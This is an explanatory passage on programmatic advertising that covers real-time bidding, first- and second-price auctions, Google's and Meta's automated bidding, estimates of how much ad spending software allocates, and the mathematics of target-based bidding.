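# Programmatic advertising as machine-allocated spending

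## How software buys an advertisement

Programmatic advertising is advertising that companies buy and deliver through software, without people negotiating each order. The buyer is an advertiser, such as a shoe retailer, a bank or a charity. The seller is anyone with an audience and space on a screen, from a local newspaper to Google. They usually trade impressions. An impression is one showing of one advertisement to one person, and it often costs less than a cent. People couldn't negotiate such small sales one at a time, so software handles the transaction, and in many campaigns it also picks the price, the audience and the advertisement. Some definitions of the term cover only independent sites and apps, while wider ones include Google's search pages and Meta's feeds, where software spends the money in much the same way.

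The advertising market also bears on how much influence humans will keep over the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies serve human wants largely because humans do most of the work and make most of the choices in them. They argue that competition will push firms to hand those choices to AI systems, and that the economy could then drift away from what people want even while each system meets its own local goal. They think firms and consumers have delegated only a small share of choices so far, and their examples are product recommendation, trading and logistics; none is from advertising. The larger thesis is disputed, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), but they also propose tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", and advertising is an obvious place to try that whether or not the thesis is right.

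### One impression on the open web

In the advertising trade, "the open web" means independent sites and apps that sell advertising space through exchanges and other intermediaries. When someone opens an article on a newspaper's site, for example, several companies' computers select an advertisement for an empty space on the page while the rest of the page loads.

1. Code in the page alerts the newspaper's selling software, known as a supply-side platform, that a space is free.
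2. The selling software offers the space to an exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. The exchange writes a bid request, a short machine-readable message about the space and its context. It typically includes the page, the type of device, a rough location and often an identifier for the reader.
3. The exchange sends the request to buying software, known as demand-side platforms, which act for advertisers. Each one checks the request against the campaigns it is running, estimates what this impression is worth to them, and sends back a bid response or declines.
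4. The exchange compares the bids and picks a winner.
5. The winner's advertisement loads in the rectangle. The advertiser now owes money for one impression, and the intermediaries take their fees out of it before the newspaper gets the rest.

This is called real-time bidding. The messages follow a shared technical standard called OpenRTB, as do the protocols in Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for outside firms that want to connect their own bidding software. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the standard's definition in *real time bidding* as bidding for individual impressions "while a consumer is waiting". It also gives the commercial reason for bidding this way, which is that a thousand impressions on one website are not all worth the same to the same buyer. The shoe retailer would pay well to reach a reader who left a pair of boots in its online basket yesterday and very little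 to reach the next reader, but a fixed price list would charge the same for both.

Geoghegan (2025), in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, written for the privacy group EPIC, puts the number of auctions across the United States and Europe at 178 trillion a year, or more than five million a second. EPIC objects to the personal information that bid requests carry, so the figure comes from a critic, but even a much lower number would be too many for people to approve each purchase. The retailer's marketing staff set up the campaign some weeks earlier and may not be working when the software buys an advertisement.

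### What the winner pays

Two payment rules matter here, and an example shows how they differ. Three advertisers want the same impression. The shoe retailer values it at 6 cents, a bank at 4 cents and a travel agency at 3 cents.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their valuations, the retailer wins and pays 4 cents for an impression it values at 6. It could not do better with any other bid. Bidding 5 cents would win at the same price, and bidding 3.5 would lose an impression worth buying. Bidding 8 would change the outcome only if a rival bid between 6 and 8, and the retailer would then pay more than the impression is worth. Economists call this kind of auction truthful because each bidder's best bid is its true valuation, whatever the others bid.

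In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the retailer bids its full valuation of 6 cents, it gains nothing by winning, because the price equals the valuation. It would rather bid just over 4 cents, but it cannot see the bank's bid, so it has to guess, and a lower bid is more likely to lose. The industry calls bidding below one's valuation bid shading. How far to shade depends on the competition. If the three valuations are drawn independently, with every amount between zero and 10 cents equally likely, and all the bidders know this, then in the standard theory each bids two-thirds of its valuation. The bids are then 4 cents, about 2.7 cents and 2 cents, and the retailer wins and pays 4 cents, as before. The exact match is partly due to the choice of numbers, but under these assumptions the two auction rules do raise the same amount on average.

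A bidder in a second-price auction needs to know only its own valuation, while a bidder in a first-price auction also needs a running estimate of everyone else's bids, which a person with a spreadsheet would struggle to produce. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, reports that Google switched its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and that Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020.

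The textbook story also assumes that a bidder wants the widest gap between value and price. Much bidding software has a different objective, such as getting the most sales within a budget or at a set average cost. With such an objective, bidding what an ad slot is worth to the advertiser is generally not the best strategy, even in a second-price auction.

### One impression on a closed platform

A closed platform is a company such as Google or Meta that sells its own advertising space through its own auction and buying tools. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds every advertisement whose keywords match the phrase closely enough. It removes the ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country or disapproved by Google, then those that fall below a minimum standard, and ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank.

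Google lists six factors in that score: the bid, the quality of the advertisement and of the page behind it, the expected effect of additions such as a phone number, the minimum thresholds, the context of the search, and how close the competition is. Google assesses these itself, and a lower bid can take a higher position. The price is harder to predict than in either textbook auction. The bid is a maximum for one click, and the advertiser often pays less, as in a second-price auction. But Google adds that an advertisement well ahead of its nearest rival may pay more per click "for the benefit of the increased certainty of winning". In a plain second-price auction, the size of the winner's lead does not affect the price.

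An advertiser can enter its own bids or have software set them, which is called auto-bidding. With Smart Bidding, Google's family of automatic strategies, the advertiser states a goal, and Google sets a separate bid in every auction using signals such as the searcher's device, city, browser, time of day and earlier visits to the advertiser's site. Auto-bidding also exists on the open web. Aggarwal and colleagues note that either the platform or a third party can own the bidder.

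Meta's system works along similar lines. In Meta's *Bidding overview*, its documentation for developers, the advertiser names the result it wants and how it wants to control the cost. Meta estimates the probability that a given person will produce that result and calculates what it calls an effective bid. Meta does not publish the full formula there, but simple arithmetic conveys the idea. An advertiser willing to pay $10 for an app installation is in effect offering 10 cents to reach someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of installing the app, and 1 cent to reach someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second person will seldom see the advertisement. Nobody excluded them; the bid for them is just too low to win. (The auction also takes the quality and relevance of the advertisement into account, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*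 explains.)

If the person makes a purchase after seeing the advertisement, code on the advertiser's site can report it to the platform. The platform matches the purchase to the advertisement, adds it to the advertiser's report, and uses it to inform later bids. The same company thus runs the auction, chooses the buyer's bid and counts the results. On the open web, separate firms can do these jobs, although Geoghegan points out that large companies often supply both the selling and the buying software, a double role over which Google was taken to court.

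### What counts as a result

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants from a customer, such as a sale, a sign-up or an app installation. Attribution is a rule that credits a conversion to an advertisement the customer saw or clicked. Incrementality refers to whether the advertisement caused the conversion, and an incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without it.

The number of attributed conversions can be very different from the number of incremental ones. Suppose the shoe retailer spends $1,000 and the platform attributes 100 sales to its advertisements, so the report shows $10 per sale. If 80 of those customers would have bought the shoes anyway, the advertisements caused only 20 sales, at $50 each. The report is still accurate, because Google describes conversions as "clicks converted to purchases or services", and all 100 customers clicked and then bought.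 But software instructed to find cheap attributed conversions can do so by finding people who were already going to buy, and the report alone doesn't show the software or the advertiser how often that has happened. Finding out requires comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who did not.

### Five levels of delegation

"Automated" covers many arrangements in this market, which differ in which decisions a person still makes. In each row of the table, software makes one more decision than in the row above. "Creative", in the fourth row, is the trade's word for the text, image or video of the advertisement.

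| Level | What the person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transaction | Goal, budget, creative, audience, placements and the bid | Which auctions fit those instructions; it enters the bid and delivers the advertisement |
| 2. Bid | Goal, budget, creative, audience and placements | Also how much to bid in each auction |
| 3. Audience and placement | Goal, budget and creative, perhaps with some exclusions | Also who sees the advertisement, and on which site, app or page |
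| 4. Creative | Goal and budget, plus raw material such as a website or product list | Also what the advertisement says and looks like |
| 5. Budget and goal | A general business aim and perhaps an outer limit | Also how much to spend and which measurable result to pursue |

From the second level on, people rely increasingly on goal-level control, setting the system's objective and limits instead of approving its individual decisions.

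Real products can span more than one of these levels. In one of Google's examples, a bank targets all of New York state, but Smart Bidding may still adjust the bid for searchers in cities where the bank has more branches, because people there are more likely to open an account. The bank has officially handed over only the bid, but the bid affects who sees the advertisement. Meta uses the advertiser's chosen result to decide who gets the advertisement, so choosing a result is also a loose way of choosing an audience. The fifth level also exists in an early form. Meta can divide a campaign's budget among its groups of advertisements, though the advertiser still sets the total. If the advertiser does not specify a result to optimize for, Meta's system uses the default for the campaign's general objective.

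### From keyword bids to goals

Search advertisers used to set a bid for each keyword by hand, or write simple rules that raised the bid when their advertisements appeared too seldom. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* recounts that advertisers short of time might update only some of their keywords, such as the top performers. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the oldest form of auto-bidding tried to get as many clicks as possible from a set of keywords within a daily budget. With Target CPA, which came later, the advertiser tells the software to win as many conversions as possible at or below a stated average cost per conversion. Target ROAS allows for conversions of unequal worth, and the advertiser tells the software to win as much conversion value as possible at or above a stated average return on advertising spend. By the spring of 2021 Google reported that more than 80% of its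 advertisers used automated bidding, though this is Google's internal count and measures the share of advertisers, not of spending. In end-to-end campaigns, chiefly Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, the platform controls bids, audiences, placements and often the creative. In March 2025 Google withdrew Enhanced CPC, in which software adjusted a hand-set bid, from its search and display campaigns. Advertisers who had not chosen a replacement were returned to manual bidding, which Google still offered in September 2026.

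## How much advertising money machines allocate

In the United States in 2025, software handled the sale of 55%, 90% or 94% of internet advertising by revenue, depending on how one treats search. All three percentages come from the same industry survey and describe only the first level of delegation, the transaction itself. Less data is available for the higher levels. Google's 80% figure for automated bidding is a share of advertisers, not of spending. Meta has given a dollar amount for campaigns in which its software also chooses who sees the advertisement, which was about 30% of its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

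### Search, social media and the American total

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, or IAB, is a trade association of media companies, brands, agencies and technology firms. Each year it commissions the accounting firm PwC to add up what sellers of internet advertising earn in the United States. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $294.6 billion, of which $162.4 billion, or 55%, was programmatic.

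Most of the other 45% is search advertising, which IAB includes in the total but leaves out of the programmatic figure. Search earned $114.2 billion, and advertisers buy most of it through automated auctions like the one Google runs for "pizza delivery". Only $18.0 billion was neither search nor programmatic. Programmatic revenue is therefore 90% of everything outside search, and programmatic and search together, at $276.6 billion, make up 94% of the total. The 94% figure is probably a little too high, because IAB's search category also includes some payments that involve no auction, such as fees for improving a site's ranking in search results. It is still the best of the three percentages for estimating how much advertising passes through an automated sale.

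Whether the $162.4 billion includes social media is less obvious. IAB defines programmatic revenue as revenue from "machine-based buying and selling of digital media" and lists several routes: real-time bidding, advertising networks, direct deals that software carries out, and a publisher's own self-serve platform. Meta's buying tools fit the last description, though the definition doesn't mention social networks by name. Simple subtraction shows that most social advertising must be in there. Social media earned $117.7 billion. If every dollar of the $18.0 billion in non-programmatic revenue came from social media, about $100 billion of social revenue would still have to sit inside the programmatic total. (This assumes that IAB's social and search figures don't overlap.)

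That leaves at most $63 billion of programmatic revenue for everyone else, including newspapers, apps, streaming television and podcasts. The figure falls to $45 billion if all social advertising is programmatic. Auctions for space beside newspaper articles, the textbook example of programmatic advertising, account for a minority of programmatic revenue.

Some of the money also involves very little delegation to software. IAB's direct deals come in several forms. In a private marketplace, software still runs an auction, but only advertisers the seller has invited can bid. In a preferred deal, the two sides fix the price and leave the quantity open. In an automated guaranteed deal, they fix both, and the software then delivers the order. It would be a stretch to say that a machine allocates that money, because people have already decided what to buy and what to pay.

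Automated selling was also common before the recent excitement about AI in advertising. Programmatic revenue made up 89% of American internet advertising revenue outside search in 2021, 84% in 2023 and 90% in 2025. It grew from $99.0 billion to $162.4 billion between 2021 and 2025, but the first level of delegation was already close to complete in 2021.

Social media appears to have contributed more to the latest growth in programmatic revenue than the channels IAB links to that growth, such as television streamed over the internet. By IAB's figures, programmatic revenue rose by $27.6 billion in 2025, while social media revenue rose by $29.0 billion. If platforms sell almost all social media advertising through self-serve tools, as seems likely, social media accounts for the whole increase, and other programmatic revenue fell slightly.

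PwC bases these amounts on an online survey of sellers, information from public sources, and conservative estimates for companies that don't take part. It does not audit the survey answers. A large error in the total is unlikely, because ten companies earn 84.1% of the revenue and the biggest sellers publish accounts. The programmatic figure is less certain, because someone has to decide which sales count as machine-based. But even if half of the $18.0 billion were misclassified, the 94% would change by only about three percentage points.

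### What else "programmatic" can mean

The market research firm EMARKETER forecasts spending on what it calls programmatic digital display, which covers any display advertisement that companies trade or deliver "via automation" (EMARKETER, 2026). This includes advertisements on social networks, native advertisements (which imitate the content around them), and blocks of advertising space that software buys without an auction.

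Although EMARKETER's definition sounds much wider than IAB's, the two are close in practice because IAB also counts self-serve platforms and guaranteed deals. The denominator makes more difference. EMARKETER measures programmatic advertising as a share of digital display, which excludes search, so its figure is necessarily well above IAB's 55%. The fair comparison is with IAB's share excluding search, which is 90%.

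EMARKETER and IAB also define "display" differently. EMARKETER includes social networks, while IAB uses the word for banners, sponsorships and similar formats, which earned $81.6 billion in 2025, and counts video separately. IAB's programmatic revenue is 199% of its display revenue, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of display advertising sold by software.

A second, much narrower forecast from EMARKETER (2026) counts only display advertising that third-party sellers trade on independent exchanges. It leaves out closed platforms ("walled gardens") such as Facebook. By IAB's figures, excluding social media alone lowers the American programmatic total by at least $100 billion. A claim that programmatic spending is rising or falling therefore means little unless it is clear whether the total includes Meta.

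### The world total

In *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, forecasts worldwide advertising revenue of $1.3 trillion in 2026, up 8.9% from 2025, excluding American political advertising. The three largest sellers outside China are Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon, and WPP Media puts their combined share of the market at 57.6%.

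WPP Media's *2025 Global End-of-Year Forecast* (2025), published six months earlier, puts the digital share of 2026 revenue at 83.7%. Applying that share to the newer total gives roughly $1.1 trillion of digital advertising. The share is based on where advertisements appear, and it includes the digital versions of television, radio, print and billboards. It therefore also counts deals that people negotiate, such as a brand's sponsorship on a streaming service.

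If software sold 94% of digital advertising everywhere, as it does in the United States, it would sell about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. This is a rough guess, because other countries may differ from the United States and WPP Media's digital category doesn't match the revenue that IAB surveys. It is probably good enough to show the order of magnitude, but it again covers only the first level.

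WPP Media also forecasts that advertising in generative search, where an AI system writes the answer to a query, will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. This forecast is about where people will see advertisements. It does not directly show how much of the buying will be automated, since a person could buy space next to a chatbot's answer manually.

### Who sets the bids

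Google's 80% figure from 2021, which concerns the second level of delegation, also appears on *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, an undated Google page that promotes the feature. Because Google states it as "more than 80%", the figure can stay true for years while use rises, so it does not show a trend.

Even if we know what share of advertisers use automated bidding, its share of spending could be almost anything. Suppose 100 companies advertise on Google. Eighty are small shops that let software bid and spend $1,000 a year each, and twenty are large chains whose staff set the bids and who spend $100,000 each. Automated bidding then covers 80% of the advertisers but 4% of the spending. If the two groups' budgets were swapped, it would cover more than 99% of the spending. An advertiser may also count as a user if it automates only one campaign in ten.

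The large chains in the first version might be more likely to keep control because they can afford specialists, but they can also afford their own bidding software. On the same page, Google says the travel company loveholidays made 57% more profit with Smart Bidding than with "its own solution". Google chose this example, so the figure doesn't show what a typical advertiser would gain. But it suggests that some companies outside Google's 80% already bid with other software. The share of money bid by software could therefore be higher than the share bid by Google's software alone.

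Percentages on a marketing agency's blog can't supply the missing data unless the agency explains whose spending it counted. An agency sees its own clients' accounts, and companies that hire agencies aren't a random sample of advertisers.

Meta's revenue, which was running at about $200 billion a year in the autumn of 2025, gives a better idea of the scale. Meta's software works out the effective bids, so this revenue belongs at the second level or above, except for any from advertising sold at prices fixed in advance. The money at this level would therefore still be very large even if all of Google's customers went back to typing in their bids.

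### Meta's end-to-end campaigns

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that revenue through its end-to-end advertising tools had passed an annual run rate of $60 billion. A run rate is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, so it may differ from what advertisers spent through the tools in 2025. If the tools were growing through the year, the actual amount was smaller.

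The run rate must therefore be compared with Meta's annualized advertising revenue. Meta earned $50.1 billion from advertising in that quarter, or $200.4 billion at an annual rate, which makes the end-to-end share 30%. This figure is approximate because Meta did not specify the period behind its run rate. If it scaled up one strong month, the share for the full quarter would be somewhat lower.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the software in these campaigns decides, for example, whom to show the advertisements to and where to show them. Separately, she discussed Meta's tools for generating images, video and music, and gave figures for their use. The $60 billion therefore belongs at the third level of delegation, and an unknown part of it at the fourth.

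Li also said that Meta had just finished changing how advertisers set up campaigns. Those seeking sales, app installations or sales leads now have end-to-end automation "turned on from the beginning", and the run rate reached $60 billion after the change. Some of these advertisers will have tested automation against their own choices and preferred it, while others will have simply left the default on. The total includes both groups, so it is good evidence of how much money Meta's software directs but poor evidence of how much advertisers trust it.

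EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers in its latest push toward automation* repeats the $60 billion run rate and names automated campaigns as a significant driver of the 23.7% growth it forecast for the following year. This does not independently confirm the run rate, which is Meta's own figure for its own product.

Meta's revenue has grown since, so a larger run rate for end-to-end campaigns does not necessarily mean a larger share. Meta (2026) reported $59.4 billion in advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026, or $237 billion at an annual rate. End-to-end campaigns would have needed a run rate of about $71 billion to keep their 30%, and a run rate of $75 billion would have put them at 32%. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) gives advertising revenue of $63.06 billion, which would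 raise the 30% mark to about $76 billion. The end-to-end total could therefore rise by a quarter in a year without any change in its share of Meta's advertising revenue.

For the other 70%, advertisers keep some control over the audience or the placements, but Meta's software still runs the auctions and estimates how likely each person is to respond.

The documented $60 billion is about 5% of world advertising revenue for 2025, which WPP Media put at a little over $1.2 trillion. The true share for end-to-end campaigns must be higher, since Google sells them too, through Performance Max.

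### The measures side by side

Each percentage for IAB and Meta below is one of their published amounts divided by another. The level shown is the minimum for everything in the numerator except the guaranteed deals in IAB's figures, where people have already agreed on the price and quantity.

| Share | Source and period | Numerator | Denominator | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | IAB, United States, 2025 | Programmatic revenue without search, $162.4 billion | All internet advertising revenue, $294.6 billion | 1 |
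| 90% | IAB, United States, 2025 | The same $162.4 billion | Internet advertising revenue without search, $180.4 billion | 1 |
| 94% | IAB, United States, 2025 | Programmatic and search revenue, $276.6 billion | All internet advertising revenue, $294.6 billion | 1 |
| 83.7% | WPP Media, world, December 2025 forecast for 2026 | Digital advertising revenue | All advertising revenue | None: includes sales that people negotiate |
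| More than 80% | Google, reported in 2021 and repeated since | Advertisers using automated bidding | Google's advertisers | 2, but counts advertisers instead of money |
| About 30% | Meta, third quarter of 2025 | End-to-end run rate, $60 billion | Advertising revenue at an annual rate, $200.4 billion | 3, partly 4 |

The table has no row for the fifth level, at which software also sets the budget and picks the goal. IAB reports early tests of AI agents buying advertising, but it finds that most progress has been in agencies' own operations and optimization, with little so far in fully autonomous buying.

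### Whether advertising is the largest case

Perhaps $1 trillion of advertising a year is sold through automated systems, so advertising may be the largest category of spending that machines allocate. Trading and logistics, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the areas where firms already delegate choices to machines, each contain another candidate.

Automated securities trading is better known than programmatic advertising, but its totals measure turnover rather than spending. Suppose a fund's software buys $100 of shares in the morning and sells them for $101 in the afternoon. The day's turnover is $201, although the fund has spent nothing beyond its trading costs. If it does the same on 250 trading days, turnover passes $50,000 on a stake of $100. A trader exchanges one asset for another of about the same value and can usually exchange it back, whereas an advertiser who pays for a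 useless impression has no asset to resell. Trading software can lose a great deal of money, and it is reasonable to ask who oversees it, but comparing its turnover with advertising revenue would make advertising look misleadingly small.

Automatic stock reordering is a stronger comparison because it is spending in the ordinary sense. A supermarket's software forecasts how much milk a shop will sell, checks the stock, and orders more from the supplier when it runs low. The retailer pays for the milk and bears the loss if nobody buys it. The total could easily be as large as advertising's, since five retailers that each let software order $200 billion of goods a year would be enough to match the $1 trillion.

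Advertising systems at the second and third levels decide more than reordering software does. They can choose the seller, the price and the person who sees the ad, millions of times a day, whereas reordering software often sets only the quantity and the date, after a human buyer has chosen the supplier and negotiated the price. But the $1 trillion is a first-level figure, and it includes guaranteed deals in which software decides even less than the supermarket's does. A comparison that counts all automated advertising transactions should therefore count all automated retail orders too. If only purchases in which software picks the audience and placement count, the documented amount for advertising is Meta's $60 billion, and a single large retailer might order more than that automatically.

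The evidence indicates that advertising is one of the largest areas of spending in which software completes the purchase. It may also be the largest in which software chooses both the price and the recipient, but confirming that would require comparable totals for automated reordering, broken down by which decisions people still make.

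## Google's target-based bidding

Under Target CPA, Google's software turns a daily budget and a target cost per conversion into a bid for every auction. Google does not publish its live system's code, but its researchers have published much of the mathematics behind this kind of bidding. Readers can use it to understand how software can calculate millions of bids from those two numbers, and how a campaign can meet its target while losing money on a third of its sales.

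### From a target to a bid

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, start from a choice among auctions. In each auction, the software has a predicted probability q that showing the advertisement will lead to a conversion, and it will pay some price p if it wins. It has to pick the auctions that give the largest expected number of conversions, which is the sum of q over the auctions it wins, under two limits:

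- Total spending must not exceed the budget, B.
- Total spending must not exceed T times the expected number of conversions, where T is the target.

The second limit means that the average cost per conversion must be at or below T, though individual conversions can cost more. If T is $50, a conversion bought for $20 leaves $30 of slack, which the software can use to buy another conversion for $80.

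If the budget is too large to matter, the software has to decide how much slack to give up for one more conversion. That depends on what else the slack could buy, which is measured by the multiplier λ, the number of extra conversions the software could expect from one more dollar of slack. The bid follows in four steps.

1. Winning an auction adds q expected conversions. It also changes the slack by Tq − p dollars, which is worth λ(Tq − p) conversions.
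2. The auction is therefore worth winning if q + λ(Tq − p) is zero or more.
3. Solving for the price gives p ≤ q(T + 1/λ).
4. In a second-price auction, the bid determines whether the advertiser wins but not what it pays. The software can therefore bid the highest acceptable price, q(T + 1/λ), and it will win the auctions that are worth winning without knowing any of the prices beforehand.

With a target of $50 and a 1/λ of $30, the software bids $80 times q, the probability of a conversion (after the click, if the advertiser pays per click). It bids $4 for someone with a 5% chance of converting and 8 cents for someone with a 0.1% chance. Search Engine Land's *Everything you need to know about Target CPA bidding*, a guide for practitioners, warns advertisers to expect "astronomically high" click prices on some keywords and no impressions on others, which is what a bid proportional to q would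 produce.

The software has no reason to bid less than Tq, or $2.50 for the person with a 5% chance, because any auction it wins for less than that brings the average cost down. It can usually bid more and still meet the target. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore takes Tq as the minimum bid in a second-price auction. If the target is so loose that winning every auction would still satisfy it, more slack is worthless, λ is zero, and the formula gives an infinite bid.

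A tight budget adds a second multiplier, μ, the number of conversions one more dollar of budget would bring. The bid becomes q(1 + λT)/(λ + μ). If the budget runs out well before the target limits bidding, λ is zero and the bid is q/μ. The bid then no longer depends on the target, which became important in August 2026.

The derivation depends on step 4. Aggarwal and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper that the formula is optimal, to within a few impressions, if and only if the auction is truthful. Google's search auction is not a plain second-price auction, so the formula is best read as a model of Target CPA, and actual bids may differ from it.

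### Adjusting the multiplier during the day

Nobody can calculate the right λ in the morning, since it depends on the prices of auctions that have not happened yet. The software has to start with a guess and correct it.

Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang give a simple rule for doing so in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022). After each auction, the software calculates g, the slack it gained or lost, which is Tq − p if it won and zero if it lost. It then multiplies λ by e^(−αg), where α is a small number that sets the speed of adjustment. Paying more than Tq makes g negative, which raises λ and lowers the next bid. Paying less makes g positive, which lowers λ and raises the next bid.

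For the same person with a 5% chance, suppose T is $50, 1/λ is $30, α is 0.002 per dollar and the bid is $4. If the campaign overspends by $100 relative to its target, 1/λ falls to about $24.60 and the bid for the next such person falls to $3.73. If the campaign instead builds up $100 of slack, 1/λ rises to about $36.60 and the bid rises to $4.33.

Feng and colleagues compare this rule with a bidder that knows every auction in advance. They prove that the value lost by not knowing future auctions grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions at most double the bound, and the loss per auction shrinks. The campaign may overshoot its target slightly under this rule, but they also give a stricter version that first bids low to build up slack and then never breaks the target. Both results assume that each auction is an independent draw from the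 same distribution, whereas real traffic varies with the time of day, and a competitor can launch a sale at any time.

Platforms must also keep campaigns within budget, often with separate software, because budget controls existed long before targets did. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining budget and target controls. In the first, one program calculates both multipliers together. In the second, two programs each calculate a bid, and the lower one goes into the auction. In the third, the target program passes its bid to the budget program, which reduces it further. The second method did nearly as well as the first, both in theory and in simulations based on a large platform's auction data. The third could miss the target badly or lose many conversions, because each program was reacting to results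 that the other had altered.

Balseiro and colleagues add that platforms treat the budget as a hard limit and the target cost as a soft one, so a campaign stops bidding when its budget is spent but may go somewhat over its target.

### Average and marginal cost

The slack that allows expensive conversions can also allow unprofitable ones. Suppose the shoe retailer sets a target of $50, and thirty conversions are available in a day at three prices. Each conversion is worth $60 to the retailer before advertising costs.

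| Conversions | Price of each | Total cost so far | Average cost so far | Profit on this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | $20 | $200 | $20 | $400 |
| Next ten | $50 | $700 | $35 | $100 |
| Last ten | $80 | $1,500 | $50 | −$200 |

The software buys all thirty conversions for $1,500. The average is exactly $50, so the software has met the target and won as many as the target allows. The retailer makes $300. If the software had stopped at twenty, the retailer would have spent $700 and made $500.

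The marginal cost is the cost of the last conversion bought, or of the next one. Here it is $80, while the average is $50. A conversion is worth buying only if it costs less than it brings in, so profit depends on the marginal cost. But the advertiser sets a target for the average cost, and its headline report also shows the average. An advertiser that checks only whether the campaign is on target won't notice the $200 loss.

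A target of $60, the value of a conversion to the retailer, would also buy all thirty. In this market, only targets between $35 and about $37 buy just the twenty profitable conversions, and the retailer can't work out that range from its own accounts because it depends on auction prices. The range also changes when those prices do. If a new rival pushed the price of the first ten conversions from $20 to $40, a target of $36 would buy nothing, although twenty conversions would still be profitable.

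The advertiser could more simply tell the software to bid $60 times q. In a second-price auction, this would buy the conversions at $20 and $50 and decline those at $80, whatever the rival did. But the advertiser would need to put a dollar value on each conversion, which can be difficult, as Aggarwal and colleagues note in their 2024 survey. A dentist who gets a new patient through an advertisement may not know whether the patient will come once or for twenty years. A target for average cost is easier to choose and defend. Some companies also accept losses on their last few sales in order to grow.

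An advertiser that keeps an average target can still estimate the marginal cost. Google's *Target CPA bidding* mentions a simulator that estimates the effect of a different target. If the simulator predicted twenty conversions for $700 at a target of $35 and thirty for $1,500 at $50, the extra ten would cost $800, or $80 each. Target ROAS has the same weakness, since a satisfactory average return can include sales that cost more than they earn.

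### When every advertiser bids this way

The prices in the table come from rivals' bids, and many rivals use the same kind of software. In their 2019 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues study the case where all of them do. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, an equilibrium exists, meaning a set of bids where no advertiser's software could do better by changing only its own bids.

They then compare the equilibrium with what a central planner could achieve by assigning impressions without auctions or any promise to individual advertisers. Because a bank's new account and a retailer's pair of shoes are not interchangeable, they value each conversion at the advertiser's target and cap each advertiser's total at its budget. By this measure, the equilibrium always achieves at least half of what the planner could.

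Half is the worst case, and the bound cannot be improved for second-price auctions in general. A simplified version of their example with two impressions shows why. At its target, the retailer values the first impression at 10 cents and the second at $1. The bank values the first at $1 and the second at nothing. A planner would give the first to the bank and the second to the retailer, for a total value of $2. But the retailer wins the second impression for free, which leaves it $1 of slack under its target. Its software uses this to outbid the bank for the first impression, paying $1 for something worth 10 cents. The software has met its target and won every conversion it could, but the bank gets nothing and the total value is $1.10. As the 10 cents shrinks towards zero, the total approaches half of the planner's.

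The result puts an upper limit on how inefficient a market of such bidders can be. It doesn't show that real markets lose half their value, and it doesn't protect any particular advertiser, as the bank's experience shows.

It also describes a market in which bids have settled, and in some markets they may not. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes examples in which two automated bidders can reach either of two stable outcomes, depending on where they start, and others in which three bidders cycle indefinitely. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) presents a bidding algorithm for advertisers with both a budget and a target. Its efficiency guarantee, half the best possible value on average, holds even if the bids keep moving.

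### Better predictions with worse results

The discussion so far takes the predicted probabilities as given, but Google keeps trying to improve them. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) shows that more accurate predictions are often not guaranteed to produce better results. Badanidiyuru co-wrote the 2019 paper and now works at Uber, which also sells advertising.

He defines an improvement strictly. The old model sorts people into groups and predicts the correct average for each group. The new one splits those groups further and again predicts the correct averages, so it contains everything the old model did and more. One of his examples has two advertisers with targets of $10 and $1, four people, and these true chances of a conversion:

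| Advertiser | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, target $10 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| B, target $1 | 8% | 30% | 3% | 70% |

The old model does not distinguish person 1 from person 2, or person 3 from person 4. Under that model, A wins the first two people in a second-price auction and B wins the last two. The new model distinguishes all four. A's predicted chance with person 2 falls from 12.5% to 5%, B's rises from 19% to 30%, and B now wins that person. But at the advertisers' targets, person 2 is worth 50 cents to A and only 30 cents to B. Total value falls from $3.23 to $3.03, or 6.2%, and the platform's revenue falls by the same amount. Both advertisers meet their targets exactly under both models.

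The expected number of conversions rises from 0.98 to 1.23, because B converts more people than A does. The outcome is worse only if A's conversions are worth ten times as much as B's, which Badanidiyuru assumes by setting each advertiser's value equal to its target. But value and target can differ, as they do for the shoe retailer, which has a $50 target and a $60 value.

Of the auctions with Target CPA bidders that Badanidiyuru studies, only the first-price auction without budgets guarantees that better predictions won't reduce revenue or value. The guarantee fails when bidders have budgets, and revenue falls by 16.8% in one example. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often a better model does harm in practice. He advises platforms to test each new model on real outcomes before trusting it, which seems sensible because even a small market can produce the problem.

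### Conversions, delays and values

Real predictions are also less accurate than the ones in these proofs, and their quality depends partly on what the advertiser reports to Google.

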